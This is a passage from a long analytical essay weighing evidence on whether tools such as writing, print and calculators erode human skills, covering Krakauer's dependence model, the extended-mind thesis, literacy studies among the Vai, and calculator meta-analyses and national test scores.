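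Together the equations produce the self-feeding loop, in which falling competence increases temptation, which increases reliance, which lowers competence further. Over a range of availability, competence then has two stable levels. At an availability of 0.6, for instance, a person can settle at a competence of 0.99 or 0.19, depending on whether they start above or below a threshold between the two. Two people with the same tool and the same access can therefore end up with very different competence if only one of them learned the task before relying on the tool.

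Above an availability of about 0.87, the competent state disappears, and even a well-trained person becomes dependent on the tool. Competence then does not return until availability falls below about 0.38. The same thresholds limit how much access people can have when they first meet the tool without ending up dependent on it, at about 0.38 for someone with no prior learning and about 0.87 for someone well trained. A simple "use it or lose it" rule has no such gap between thresholds, because the same amount of use should eventually produce the same skill. Krakauer concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before they hand out calculators, and he extends the argument to AI.

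### How well the model holds up

The thresholds are calculated from a set of baseline parameters, not measured, and different parameters would move them. Availability has no unit, so nobody can say whether a calculator in a school cupboard rates 0.3 or 0.6. A calculator on a phone that its owner always carries should presumably rate close to 1, which is above 0.87, the threshold past which the model predicts that even people who learned arithmetic first will lose it.

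Krakauer collected no new data; the paper fits curves to published summaries or compares its results with them. Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect, because it comes from pilots who lose confidence in hand-flying and so rely more on automation. The decay curve uses the trend from Arthur and colleagues, which Krakauer used to derive half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. These figures seem too precise for the data, which show a greater loss after two weeks than after two months.

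Changing the parameters alone would not fix the model's account of calculators. Krakauer writes that an adult who mastered arithmetic first "keeps unaided arithmetic while offloading calculation", but the equations describe an adult who barely offloads at all. At an availability of 0.6, solving the second equation for the competent state gives a reliance of about 0.01, so this adult hands the calculator one step in a hundred. An adult who hands over nine in ten ends up with a skill level of 0.08, however good their schooling. The model thus explains why skilled people might avoid a tool, but not how an accountant can use one all day and still do long division. The Bjorks' theory explains that case more easily. Storage strength slows forgetting, so skill built over many years should fade slowly, whereas Krakauer gives everyone the same decay rate.

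Transparency is a further difficulty, because a calculator hides its working as thoroughly as GPS does, and nobody learns long division by watching its display. Under Krakauer's rule, a sufficiently opaque tool destroys every user's skill, even an expert's, yet he accepts that adults taught arithmetic in childhood can still do it by hand decades later. If those adults keep the skill because their schooling lets them reconstruct what the calculator does, then transparency depends on the user's education as well as on the tool, and an experienced navigator should be equally protected against GPS.

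The result for opaque tools also follows partly from the model's assumptions. The calculation caps a person's starting competence at the tool's transparency, so an expert navigator using a device rated 0.25 would start at 0.25. Removing that cap would not help much, because in the first row of the table even a person who never delegates a step to the device settles at 0.25. It is as though practising without GPS could teach no more than GPS reveals. Krakauer says the model covers only people who always work with tools, but many navigators learned with a map before they owned a GPS.

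Krakauer's prediction can still be checked by giving two groups the same lessons and the same tool, one starting with the lessons and the other with the tool, and testing both without the tool long afterwards. If he is right, their skill levels should still differ even when their later use of the tool is identical, whereas they should converge if disuse alone explains the loss of skill. He also proposes raising one group's access and then lowering it, to see whether skill returns at the level of access where it vanished. He notes that no study has yet measured all of the model's quantities in one system.

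### Whether the person alone is the right thing to test

All of these theories assume that what matters is how well people perform without the tool. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers reject this assumption. Their example is the computer game Tetris, in which players must fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can rotate a shape in their heads in about a second, or on the screen in about 0.3 seconds by pressing a button, and they press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. We would call this rotation thinking if it happened in the head, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason not to call it thinking when part of the process happens on a screen.

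Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to belief with the case of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it.

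On this view, testing calculator users without their calculators is a strange way to measure their abilities. Clark and Chalmers write that removing the external part lowers competence "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". They have some sympathy with the objection that real thinking must be portable and that a pocket calculator isn't always at hand, but answer that the tool only has to be reliably there when the person needs it. Gertler, who restates the argument in order to criticise it, uses the example of a calculator that its owner keeps clipped to her at all times. Salomon and colleagues had already asked whether intelligence belongs to the person or to the joint system. Perkins (1993) later concentrated on effects *with* technology and treated thinking as spread across people, symbols and objects.

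One objection to the extended view is that tools break, run out of power or get left at home. Clark and Chalmers answer that brains fail too, through injury, drink and sleep. Rare failures may also do little harm. Suppose people score 95 on a task with a tool, but without it a skilled person scores 80 and an unskilled person 20. If the tool works 99 times out of 100, their averages are 94.85 and 94.25. For restaurant bills the difference is negligible, and the extended view seems right. For a pilot the difference matters, because a single failure can kill everyone on board. A shared tool can also fail for all its users at once, as in a navigation outage, whereas people do not all fall asleep at the same time.

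The worry that a tool will be wrong is harder to answer than the worry that it will be missing, because a faulty tool is still there and seems to be working. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* describes experiments in which researchers secretly added items to the external stores people were using as memory. People rarely noticed, and they often came to remember the added items as real. Otto would be in the same position if somebody altered his notebook.

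Unaided skill can therefore matter even to someone who cares only about how well the person and tool perform together. A person who multiplies 1,237 by 456 on a calculator but leaves off the 6 will see 55,665. Anyone who can estimate that the answer should be near 600,000 will know to try again.

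## Comparing readers with non-readers: writing and print

Writing is about 5,500 years old, and nobody tested people's memories before it arrived. Researchers cannot now run a randomised trial of its arrival, but they can teach illiterate adults to read. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017) did this in India for *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*. After six months of lessons, activity in the visual cortex had become more closely coordinated with activity deeper in the brain. But these adults had always lived among people who write, and the scans did not measure memory.

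Most of the evidence instead compares people who can read with people who cannot. Readers have usually been to school, where they got years of practice answering odd questions from strangers, and they are often richer. A fair comparison needs people who learned to read without going to school, and few places have them.

### Memory before writing

Thamus's warning assumes that people without writing have better memories. The usual evidence is the bard who has memorized a whole epic word for word. In the 1930s the classicist Milman Parry and his assistant Albert Lord went to Yugoslavia to record illiterate men who still sang epics in coffee houses.

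One singer, Đemo Zogić, said he had learned a song from Sulejman Makić in a single night. He insisted that he sang it "word for word, and line for line" as he had heard it, and that he would sing it the same way in twenty years. Lord compared the two men's versions, both in Parry's collection, and reports in *Singers*, a chapter of *The Singer of Tales* (1960), that they are recognisably the same story in different words. He did not think Zogić was lying, because the singers had no clear idea of what a word or a line was and used "word for word" as an emphatic way of saying "the same".

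The singers composed each song as they performed it rather than reciting a fixed text. They sang ten to twenty lines a minute, using stock phrases that fitted the ten-syllable line and stock scenes such as the assembly or the arrival of a letter. Some had songs read to them from printed books, but they used a book as they used another singer's performance, taking the story and supplying much of the wording themselves. *Songs and the Song*, a later chapter of the same book, describes how Avdo Međedović heard a song of 2,294 lines and straight away sang his own version, which ran to 6,313. In an extraordinary feat of memory and invention, he had kept the story and added much of the detail himself.

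The psychologist Ian Hunter went further and argued that long word-for-word recall hardly exists without writing. *Bede, monastic grammatica and reminiscence* (2010) opens with a passage in which he defines such recall as at least 50 words in sequence with no errors. He believed that people develop this ability in response to written text, and that readers who credit it to non-literate societies are projecting their own habits onto them. The anthropologist Jack Goody, who recorded a long ritual recitation called the Bagre in northern Ghana, came to a similar view. Goody, Fara and Patterson write in *Memory in Oral Tradition* (1998) that exact recall is generally harder in oral cultures, partly because there is often no call for it.

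The best-known counterexample to Hunter's rule is the Vedic hymns of India. Brahmin reciters learn them syllable by syllable and practise them in rearranged patterns, such as overlapping pairs of words, that expose mistakes. Tradition holds that they did this for centuries before anyone wrote the hymns down, though Goody doubted it. If the tradition is right, the rule has a large exception, but the reciters still needed a way to check themselves and had to build it into their training.

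Hunter's argument rests on a lack of documented cases, but documenting a case takes a transcript or a recording, which a society without writing cannot produce. Nobody can rule out that some singer in 1000 BCE could repeat 500 words exactly. But Parry and Lord removed the main reason for believing that such people were common.

In Lord's account, writing gradually ended the singing of stories. Once enough people could read, audiences turned to books and fewer boys spent their youth learning to sing. The singing disappeared first in the towns, where the first schools were. This was a real loss of an unaided skill, but it did not happen in the way Thamus described, because the old singers did not grow forgetful by relying on notes.

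Direct tests of memory are surprisingly rare. Smalle, Szmalec and colleagues compared 20 illiterate adults with 20 matched adults who could read (*Literacy improves short-term serial recall of spoken verbal but not visuospatial items*). The readers were better at repeating spoken items in order, but no better at reproducing positions in space. This is the opposite of what Thamus predicted, but the samples are small, and holding a short list in mind for a few seconds is very different from remembering a speech for years. Schooling may also explain some of the gap. Kolinsky, Gabriel and colleagues (2020) found that children's memory for order varied with school level as well as age (*The influence of age, schooling, literacy, and socioeconomic status on serial-order memory*).

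### The opposite claim, that writing improved the mind

In the twentieth century, by contrast, the most influential broad claim about writing was that it improved thinking. Goody and Watt (1963), in *The Consequences of Literacy*, described oral cultures as passing on knowledge through conversation and storing it only in memory, so people can quietly drop or alter whatever no longer suits them. Written records stay fixed, so readers can notice when two accounts conflict, and Goody and Watt linked this to the growth of history and formal logic in Greece. Ong, in *Orality and Literacy*, extended the idea to individual minds and described thought in oral cultures as "situational rather than abstract". Scholars call these claims the literacy thesis.

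Ong drew on interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria held in Central Asia in 1931 and 1932. Luria showed villagers a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which did not belong. Many who could not read refused to leave out the log, since the tools were useless without wood. He also told them that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. They typically replied that they had never been there and could not say. Villagers with even a year or two of schooling usually left out the log and answered "white".

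Such answers are weak evidence about reasoning. A farmer who won't make claims about bears he has not seen may understand the logic but be unwilling to go along with the exercise. The villagers who answered as Luria expected had also attended classes or joined collective farms, so reading was only one of several differences, and Luria himself attributed the change to the upheaval as a whole. He also reported that unschooled villagers were less prone to some visual illusions, but researchers who compared readers with non-readers more carefully found no effect of literacy, according to PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy*. The researchers noted that they had tested the effect of literacy, not culture.

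### The Vai of Liberia

From 1973 to 1978, the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole worked in one of the few places where people learned to read without going to school. The Vai, a mainly Muslim people on the coast of Liberia, had devised their own script about 150 years earlier. Between 20% and 25% of Vai men could read and write it, and they learned it from one another rather than from professional teachers. Some Vai had also learned Arabic script by studying the Qur'an, and some had learned English at school. Scribner and Cole had Luria's interviews in mind, as Spinuzzi's *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (2018) recounts.

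Because the community used three scripts, they could estimate separately what was associated with each kind of literacy. If reading itself changes the mind, men who knew only the Vai script should differ from their neighbours who could not read. If schooling is responsible, only the men who read English, which they had learned at school, should differ.

In *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole (1978) describe three rounds of testing. In the first, they gave more than 700 adults a set of tests that included the sorting and reasoning tasks on which others had based the literacy thesis. More years of schooling were associated with better scores, but knowing the Vai script was not.

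Next they tested a narrower idea, that learning to read teaches people to think about language itself. They asked people to define words, explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, and reason from the stated premises of a syllogism. Readers did slightly better on some tasks. But people who did well on one task were hardly more likely to do well on another, so there was no sign that reading had improved a general ability.

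After a year with few results, Scribner and Cole reversed their approach. They first observed how Vai readers used the script, then designed tests around those uses. The readers mostly wrote letters, from one to forty a month. A letter has to make sense to someone who is not there, and Vai writers customarily start by stating what the letter is about. So the researchers taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it, without the board, to someone who had never seen the game.

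Reading the script takes a different skill. It does not mark tone, which changes the meaning of Vai words, and it leaves no gaps between words. Readers say a string of syllables aloud repeatedly, varying the tone and length, until they recognize a sentence. To test for that skill, the researchers played recordings of slowly spoken sentences, with pauses between either words or syllables, and checked whether listeners could repeat and understand them.

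| Task | Vai-script readers compared with non-readers |
|---|---|
| Sorting objects; verbal reasoning | No significant difference |
| Explaining a grammatical error in spoken Vai | Slightly better |
| Explaining a board game, face to face or in a dictated letter | Far better |
| Repeating sentences broken into words | No better |
| Repeating sentences broken into syllables | Advanced readers better than everyone else |

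Scribner and Cole's *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) reports a similar pattern for memory. People who had studied the Qur'an did better at recalling a list that grew by one word at a time, which resembles the way pupils build up verses, but not at recalling words in any order or retelling a story. Practice had improved the form of memory they had practised. Scribner and Cole did not report that readers of any script had worse memories than non-readers.

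Nobody assigned Vai men to learn the script, so some of the differences may have existed before the readers learned it. A man who explains things well may be more eager to write letters, and one who is good at hearing syllables may be more likely to become an advanced reader. On every task, including the two where readers did best, some non-readers also scored highly.

The bigger limitation is that the Vai used their script for few purposes. They wrote letters, business ledgers and lists of funeral gifts, and a handful of scholars kept diaries or family histories. Scribner and Cole accepted that where people use writing for many complicated tasks, the separate skills might add up to something like the general improvement that the literacy thesis predicts. By the same reasoning, a man who writes four letters a month does not rely much on writing to remember things, so the absence of harm among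 the Vai is only modest evidence that writing does not harm a scholar with a library.

### What learning to read does to the brain

Brain scans can detect changes that no test was designed to find. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil for *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*. Ten could not read, 22 had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned at school as children. The late learners make it possible to separate the effects of reading from those of childhood schooling, much as the Vai script did.

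Better readers responded more strongly to written words in a patch of the left hemisphere called the visual word form area. Their response to spoken sentences in a region that processes speech sounds was also about twice as strong as that of illiterate people. Most of the changes also appeared in people who learned to read as adults, so these changes did not depend on childhood schooling.

Learning to read may weaken part of the brain's response to faces. The patch that readers use for words also responds to faces, which people were looking at long before writing existed. When Dehaene and colleagues compared the ten illiterate adults with eleven readers from similar social backgrounds, the readers' response to faces at that spot was weaker. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. Across all 63 people the trend was much less certain, and would arise by chance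 about one time in eleven. The reduction appeared only around the places that responded most strongly to faces, not in them, and mainly in people who had learned to read as children. The team left it to later research to test whether readers were actually worse at perceiving faces.

A larger study in India did not find this loss. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, scanned people who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate. Reading made the brain's responses to text and faces more alike, but did not weaken the response to anything other than text. *The emergence of the visual word form*, based on repeated scans of children learning to read, also reports that the areas for faces, houses and objects were largely in place by age five or six and changed very little over almost two years.

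A weaker signal in one patch of cortex does not mean that someone recognises fewer people. *Does Neuronal Recycling Result in Destructive Competition?* describes a direct test of recognition in 97 people from the same socioeconomic background with different levels of literacy. Better readers were also better at recognition, even after the researchers allowed for general ability and familiarity with tests. This is stronger evidence than any of the scans because the test measured the ability people were worried about.

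The evidence for some of the benefits has proved equally weak. In *How does literacy affect speech processing?*, Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reject the idea that reading strengthens the brain's response to speech, and argue that it improves connections between brain regions instead.

One small drawback of learning to read has better support. *A cultural side effect* describes an experiment in which people had to say whether two pictures showed the same object, regardless of which way it faced. Flipping one picture left to right hardly affected people who could not read, as long as the object was familiar, but it interfered with readers' judgments. Readers of the Latin alphabet have to learn to tell *b* from *d*, and they seem to carry the habit of distinguishing mirror images over to objects for which it is no use. No critic of writing predicted this effect, and it seems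 unlikely to matter much in practice.

### Print and the trained memory

No study of print is comparable to the Vai study. Nobody tested scholars' memory in 1440 and then gave similar scholars the same test in 1540, so there are no scores from which to calculate an effect size. The evidence consists of surviving manuals and notebooks, and what people wrote about their own habits.

The historian Frances Yates made the best case that print led Europeans to lose a mental skill. *The Art of Memory* (1966) traces a technique that Roman orators used to deliver long speeches. The orator memorized the layout of a building and imagined a striking image for each point in a different spot. While speaking, he imagined walking through the building and coming to each image in order. Medieval writers adapted the method for religious purposes. Yates argued that the printed book made these great stores of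 images unnecessary.

The dates suggest that print did not simply replace the art of memory. Some of the most elaborate systems that Yates describes are Giordano Bruno's, which he began publishing in 1582, well over a century after Gutenberg. The art also faced criticism as well as competition from print. Humanist teachers such as Erasmus preferred study and good order to artificial images, and some Protestants distrusted mental images as they distrusted painted ones. Print may well have hastened the art's decline, but we cannot tell from the record by how much.

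The art of memory was also a product of literate culture from the start. The oldest surviving Latin handbook on it compares the places in the building to a wax tablet and the images to letters. Its users were educated people who could write but also chose to train their memories, and most of their contemporaries never learned it. Competitors in memory championships still use the same method, so print did not remove people's capacity to learn it.

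Ann Blair's work on information overload shows that scholars took notes on a huge scale when there were too many books to remember. Gessner, who had complained about the abundance of books, explained how to make an index by copying out entries, cutting the sheet into slips and sorting them. Note-taking was a laborious form of cognitive offloading, since the reader still had to choose each passage and write it out. Some teachers recommended it because it fixed a passage in the mind, the same benefit that Trithemius claimed for copying. The scholars Blair studied may have remembered less than their predecessors, or as much while also knowing where to find a great deal more. We can't tell which from their notebooks, and scholars who relied on memory alone left fewer notebooks to study.

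### Scoring Thamus

Thamus's prediction that writing would cause forgetfulness looks overblown as a broad claim. Nobody has shown that readers have worse memories in general, and the few direct tests tend to favor readers. This conclusion is tentative because the studies used short lists and simple tasks, and every non-reader in them lived in a world that already had writing.

Thamus's prediction has more support if it is narrowed to particular memory skills. Where reading spread, fewer people learned to compose epics aloud, and after print fewer people trained their memories with imaginary buildings. The size of both declines is unknown, other causes contributed, and few people had either skill to begin with. The practical harm was also slight, because a written copy preserves a speech or a story more reliably than a singer does. However, people who valued the singing for its own sake lost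 something that a book does not replace.

When Thamus predicted that readers would seem wise, he could have meant that they would impress other people or that they would fool themselves. There is some evidence for the first. The Vai gave high status to men who could read, although these men did no better than their neighbours on the general tests. Makić told Parry's interviewer that he could not repeat a song immediately after hearing it, because "anybody who can't write can't do it". Lord points out in *Singers* that this was backwards, since the singers could do it and literate people could not. Still, the Vai may have respected readers because they were useful, as somebody had to record who gave what at a funeral.

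These studies don't show whether readers fool themselves, because the researchers never asked people how much they thought they understood and then checked. Vai letters about timber and debts were also unlikely to produce the kind of false wisdom Thamus had in mind. His prediction therefore remains unresolved for writing, and the closest modern tests are of people who feel more knowledgeable after searching the internet.

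## Classroom trials and arithmetic records: calculators

Researchers could test the effects of calculators much more directly than those of writing. They lent calculators to one class but not another, then tested both on paper. By the mid-1980s, Worth could cite more than 150 studies against the belief that pupils who used calculators would not learn the basics. Yet over the following decades, American 17-year-olds became much worse at fractions, and Canadian and Northern Irish undergraduates became much worse at arithmetic.

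The trial results are compatible with the fall in scores. Most trials measured the effect of adding calculators to the usual arithmetic lessons. The pupils whose scores fell also had calculators, but their lessons had changed too.

### Adding calculators to ordinary lessons

Hembree pooled 79 reports on calculators in American schools in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984), and published the results with Donald Dessart in 1986. Pupils taught with calculators did slightly better than other pupils when tested with only pencil and paper. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) lists the average difference in calculation skill as 0.14 standard deviations, which puts the typical pupil taught with calculators at about the 55th percentile of those taught without them.

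Grade 4, where pupils are nine or ten, was the exception. The calculator groups were 0.15 behind, and Hembree concluded that sustained use at that age appears to damage basic skills. That average came from only seven results, and with a dozen grades checked, there is a fair chance that one will look bad by luck. But harm at that age is also plausible, because many American nine-year-olds are partway through learning to multiply, and the Bjorks' theory implies that a calculator hinders learning most when a pupil can almost find the answer without it.

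Ellington (2000), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*, repeated the exercise with 53 later studies and published an updated version in 2003. When pupils could use calculators in the test, those taught with them were about 0.43 standard deviations ahead in computation. When nobody could, so that the test measured unaided performance, the difference was about 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

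Results varied around that near-zero average. In the 2000 analysis, weaker pupils taught with calculators were 0.30 ahead on pencil-and-paper computation, although this figure is based on seven results, after Ellington removed an eighth, of −1.09, as an outlier. Stronger pupils were 0.31 behind on average. Their ten results ranged from −1.33 to 0.54, and Ellington concluded that calculators neither helped nor hindered them. A reader could reasonably be more concerned about that group than Ellington was. In four studies of graphing calculators, which can plot equations as well as do sums, pupils were also behind on computation, by an average of 0.27.

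These studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Ellington describes the designs as quasi-experimental, meaning that researchers generally compared existing groups instead of assigning pupils at random. Neither she nor Hembree excluded studies for poor design. About four in ten of the studies Ellington reviewed lasted thirty school days or less. Nearly 70% included pupils in grades 8 to 12, who had learned basic arithmetic years earlier. Kindergarten and first grade appeared in one study each, and second grade in none.

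The studies also provided very little evidence on whether pupils kept their skills. Only three of the 53 retested pupils later, after gaps of two to twelve weeks. The calculator groups did slightly worse in all four of the resulting pencil-and-paper comparisons. The average effect was −0.14, with a margin of error from −0.39 to 0.11, so the true effect could be a moderate loss or a small gain.

### When schools taught mental arithmetic alongside

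The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, commissioned a review from Hodgen and colleagues, who conclude that calculators do not generally hinder arithmetic and rate the evidence as strong. But they advise against daily use in primary school. Their rating relies mainly on the two American meta-analyses, whose studies appeared between 1969 and 2002, so it provides little evidence about children who grow up with a calculator on a phone.

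The most encouraging English evidence comes from the Calculator-Aware Number project, which began in some primary schools in 1986. According to Foxman and Duffin's *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*, the project's pupils had calculators to explore from age six, and their teachers did not teach them the standard written methods. A critic would have expected these children to be unable to do arithmetic without a calculator.

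Kenneth Ruthven followed up pupils who had spent all of primary school in project schools. Hodgen and colleagues report that these pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent at it and used calculators less than pupils in comparison schools. Their teachers had explicitly taught them to break numbers apart and work in their heads, and expected them to decide sensibly when to use a calculator. Children in the comparison schools had daily quick-fire questions, which taught them that they should do mental calculation fast or give up.

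This result is hard to reconcile with Krakauer's advice to teach arithmetic before handing out calculators. It suggests children can learn arithmetic and calculator use together if the teaching is good enough. But the schools had agreed to take part and had a great deal of help. Foxman and Duffin warn that other schools could not be expected to get the same results without similar support. Janet Duffin had been the project's evaluator. An Australian project with control groups had very similar results, but neither approach spread widely in Britain.

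Results from ordinary classroom use look less favourable for young children. A five-year English study found lower attainment both where pupils rarely had access to calculators and where they had access on most days. In a 2007 international comparison, ten-year-olds did worse in countries that allowed free calculator use than in countries that restricted or banned it, while fourteen-year-olds did better with free use than under a ban. These are correlations between very different school systems. In an earlier comparison, Korea and Switzerland scored well and introduced calculators late, but France also scored well without banning them.

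### Scores without the calculator

Loveless (2004), in *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps*, analysed individual questions from an American national test that had hardly changed since 1973. He compared the share of correct answers in three different years on questions that simply asked pupils to compute. None of the pupils in this table had a calculator.

| Age | Skill | 1982 | 1990 | 1999 |
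|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Addition | 71.4% | 75.7% | 75.5% |
| 9 | Subtraction | 53.4% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| 9 | Multiplication | 37.4% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| 9 | Division | 44.3% | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| 13 | Whole numbers | 92.7% | 91.4% | 89.5% |
| 13 | Fractions | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.3% |
| 13 | Percentages | 39.1% | 38.8% | 46.7% |
| 17 | Fractions | 66.9% | 75.8% | 55.5% |
| 17 | Decimals | 51.3% | 50.4% | 46.3% |
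| 17 | Percentages | 56.3% | 66.5% | 70.0% |

The sharp fall in 17-year-olds' fractions scores is by far the largest change, but it is based on only three questions. Most of the other declines in the 1990s were small. Nine-year-olds were still better at all four operations in 1999 than in 1982, and older pupils got better at percentages.

In the same test, the organisers gave calculators to a random sample of nine-year-olds, who answered ten of the same questions as children working on paper. In 1999 the calculator group got 85.3% right and the paper group 57.2%. Loveless took the difference as support for the fear that calculators act as a crutch, but a calculator helps any child who has not yet learned to multiply, whatever the reason. If calculators had been creating dependence, the gap should have grown. His figures for the changes over time imply that it was about 29 points in 1982,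 when few elementary teachers allowed calculators in lessons, and about 28 points in 1999.

The Canadian decline was steeper. *Declines in Numeracy Skill among University Students* (LeFevre, Douglas and Wylie, 2017) reports that students aged 18 to 24 were about half as fluent in 2010 as in the early 1990s at solving problems such as 34 + 17 and 127 × 9. Fluency here combines speed and accuracy. Carleton University's *Math Fluency Practice* reports an earlier part of the decline, with students educated in the 1990s 20% less fluent than those educated in the 1980s.

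Gerry Mulhern and Judith Wylie found a similar pattern in Northern Ireland, using a broader test that also covered algebra, graphs and probability. Students averaged 53% in 1992, and a comparable group averaged 41% in 2002. In 2013 psychology students scored 46% and medical students 73%. That 27-point gap is more than twice the earlier 12-point fall, so even a modest change in who goes to university could explain a good part of a decline among undergraduates. The Canadian comparison controlled for gender and some other factors, but it has the same weakness.

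### Calculators or the curriculum

In 1989 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics published standards warning that "paper and pencil computations cannot continue to dominate the curriculum". By 2000 all but two American states had modelled their standards on these, and publishers had rewritten their textbooks to match. Loveless names this reform and the growing use of calculators as plausible causes of the decline in the 1990s, but does not claim to know how much each contributed.

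The timing of the decline does not rule out calculators as a cause. Most scores held steady or rose in the 1980s, as calculators became common, and fell only after the standards appeared, but calculators reached homes well before they reached lessons. Ellington cites a 1982 estimate that fewer than 20% of elementary teachers gave pupils access to them in mathematics. The 17-year-olds who did well on fractions in 1990 were nine in 1982, so most of them had probably learned arithmetic without a calculator in class. Those who did badly in 1999 were nine in 1991, when classrooms had both more calculators and the new standards.

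The younger children's scores give less reason to blame calculators. By the late 1980s, between 20% and 50% of elementary classes used them to some extent, according to the Los Angeles Times. Yet nine-year-olds in 1990 scored higher than those in 1982 on every operation.

The pattern across skills also points to the curriculum as the cause. A calculator does percentages as easily as decimals, so if pupils were losing skills because calculators did the work, they should have got worse at both. But they got better at percentages and worse at decimals. Their performance fell most on fractions, which a basic calculator cannot display. Changes in what teachers spent time on could explain this, since the reformers wanted more data and statistics, where percentages are useful.

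There is a similar hint in test scores from England. Foxman and Duffin report that number scores fell between 1982 and 1987, while scores in some other topics, including probability and statistics, rose. Schools had more calculators by 1987, but primary teachers seldom used them, and number scores had been low before calculators were generally available in schools.

The curriculum explanation fits Canada less well. Many provinces broadened their mathematics syllabus in the late 1990s, and LeFevre and colleagues suggest that this left teachers with too many topics to give pupils enough practice. But a student who was 20 in 2003 had turned 12 in 1995, before most of those changes. The changes may explain much of the later decline, but they came too late to explain all of the earlier one, unless teachers had already begun to cut practice on their own.

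LeFevre and colleagues also found that the decline in fluency correlated with the age at which students said they had started using a calculator. This is the most direct evidence against the calculator in the university studies, but later students both started younger and were less fluent, so anything else that changed steadily over those twenty years would show the same correlation. Comparing students of the same age and year would be more convincing, though even then a struggling child might have been given a calculator sooner.

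The American survey data are also inconclusive. In 1996 black and Hispanic fourth graders were about twice as likely as white ones to report using a calculator every day in mathematics lessons. If daily use were the main cause, both groups should have lost more skill than white students. Among 17-year-olds, black students' fraction scores fell by more than 33 points in the 1990s, compared with 18 for white students, but Hispanic students' scores fell by about the same amount as white students'. The survey also covered younger children than those whose scores fell so sharply.

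Calculators and curriculum were never fully separate causes. The 1989 standards recommended calculators from kindergarten to grade 4, and a National Research Council report the following year called for calculator-based teaching to replace most written drills, on the grounds that calculators had made routine computation less important. Without a cheap machine that could do long division, far fewer people would have proposed teaching less of it. The fear that pupils would not learn the basics was therefore warranted for arithmetic fluency, but much of the harm probably came through a decision about teaching time, which schools could have made differently.

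### How a trial can miss what happens to a generation

Suppose a trial has two classes that each work forty problems a week by hand, and one also uses calculators to check answers and explore larger numbers. The two classes are likely to finish with similar skills. Ten years later, the school cuts the work to fifteen problems a week because everyone has a calculator. The trial cannot predict how this will affect pupils, because it never compared forty problems with fifteen. Most of the trials that Hembree and Ellington pooled had this design, with both groups following the same traditional lessons.

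For typical classes, Ellington's results give little support to the idea that calculators cause a small loss each term, which short trials miss but which adds up over ten years of school. Pupils in mixed-ability groups were 0.08 ahead on written computation, with a margin of error from −0.01 to 0.18, so any loss during the trials would have been very small. A later loss is more plausible, because few studies tested pupils again after a gap. A loss in the early grades is also possible, since few studies covered those grades.

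Some of the disagreement may also come from what the tests measured. When Canadian students solved simple divisions such as 48 ÷ 6, they reported recalling the answer from memory only about 40% of the time. Otherwise they subtracted sixes repeatedly, worked from a fact they knew, or guessed. LeFevre and colleagues conclude that these students understood division but were slow at it. Pupils who used repeated subtraction would get full credit on a school test that marked only the answers, if they had enough time, but they would get a lower score on the Canadian fluency measure.

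A newer laboratory experiment shows how a convenient calculator might keep people from memorising answers. In *Expediting arithmetic automaticity*, Pyke, Bourque and LeFevre (2018) had people learn unfamiliar arithmetic problems. Each time a problem came up, people could either recall the answer or compute it. One group computed without a calculator, another with a normal calculator, and a third with a calculator whose keys were scrambled. People remembered the answers best after practising with the scrambled calculator.

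Pyke and colleagues had expected this, because people have a reason to try their memory first when a calculator is awkward to use. Trying to remember strengthens the memory, which is consistent with the Bjorks' work. If so, the damage comes from using a calculator before trying to remember, and a teacher could reduce it by having pupils try first. The experiment used facts that were new to the participants, so it does not show that adults forget multiplication tables they already know.

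### Whether the lost fluency mattered

The evidence goes against the broader fears on Worth's list, such as the fear that using a calculator requires no thought. Hodgen and colleagues list gains in problem solving of about 0.2 standard deviations in both meta-analyses, and pupils taught with calculators also liked mathematics more. Some of the gain in problem solving may come from having a calculator in the test, but Ellington's abstract also reports better problem solving when pupils had to work without one. The fear that calculators would harm mathematical thinking as a whole was exaggerated, at least over the length of a school trial.

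John Saxon's argument that later mathematics depends on drill is harder to dismiss. A student who has to work out 7 × 8 during an algebra problem has less attention left for the algebra. *The Hierarchical Relations Among Mathematical Competencies* describes tests of 236 undergraduates that fit this account. Skill at addition and subtraction predicted skill at multiplication and division, which predicted performance on fractions, which predicted performance on algebra. But someone who is generally good at mathematics will tend to be good at all of these, so the results do not show that more practice at adding would have improved anyone's algebra.

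University teachers say they see the damage directly. LeFevre and colleagues describe psychology students whose trouble with simple arithmetic kept them from following statistics. They think this can start a cycle in which weak skills make students anxious, and anxiety takes up attention they need for the problem. Brenda Smith-Chant, a psychologist quoted in University Affairs' *Big drop in math skills of entering students*, said that many students leave psychology because it requires a statistics course. These observations come from researchers who study arithmetic and were already worried about students' skills, and they concern students who chose a subject without expecting much mathematics.

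Test scores give mixed evidence on whether pupils need fluent arithmetic for the rest of school mathematics. Tramonte and Emery (2026) reported that Canadian 15-year-olds' mathematics had declined in every province by 2025, but a decline that broad could have many causes besides weak arithmetic. In the United States, Loveless noted that scores on the main national test and on state tests rose strongly while computation declined, which should have been difficult if fluent arithmetic were essential. However, the main national test let fourth graders use calculators on more than a third of the questions, and most states allowed them too, so pupils could have improved on these tests without becoming better prepared for a course that requires calculating unaided.

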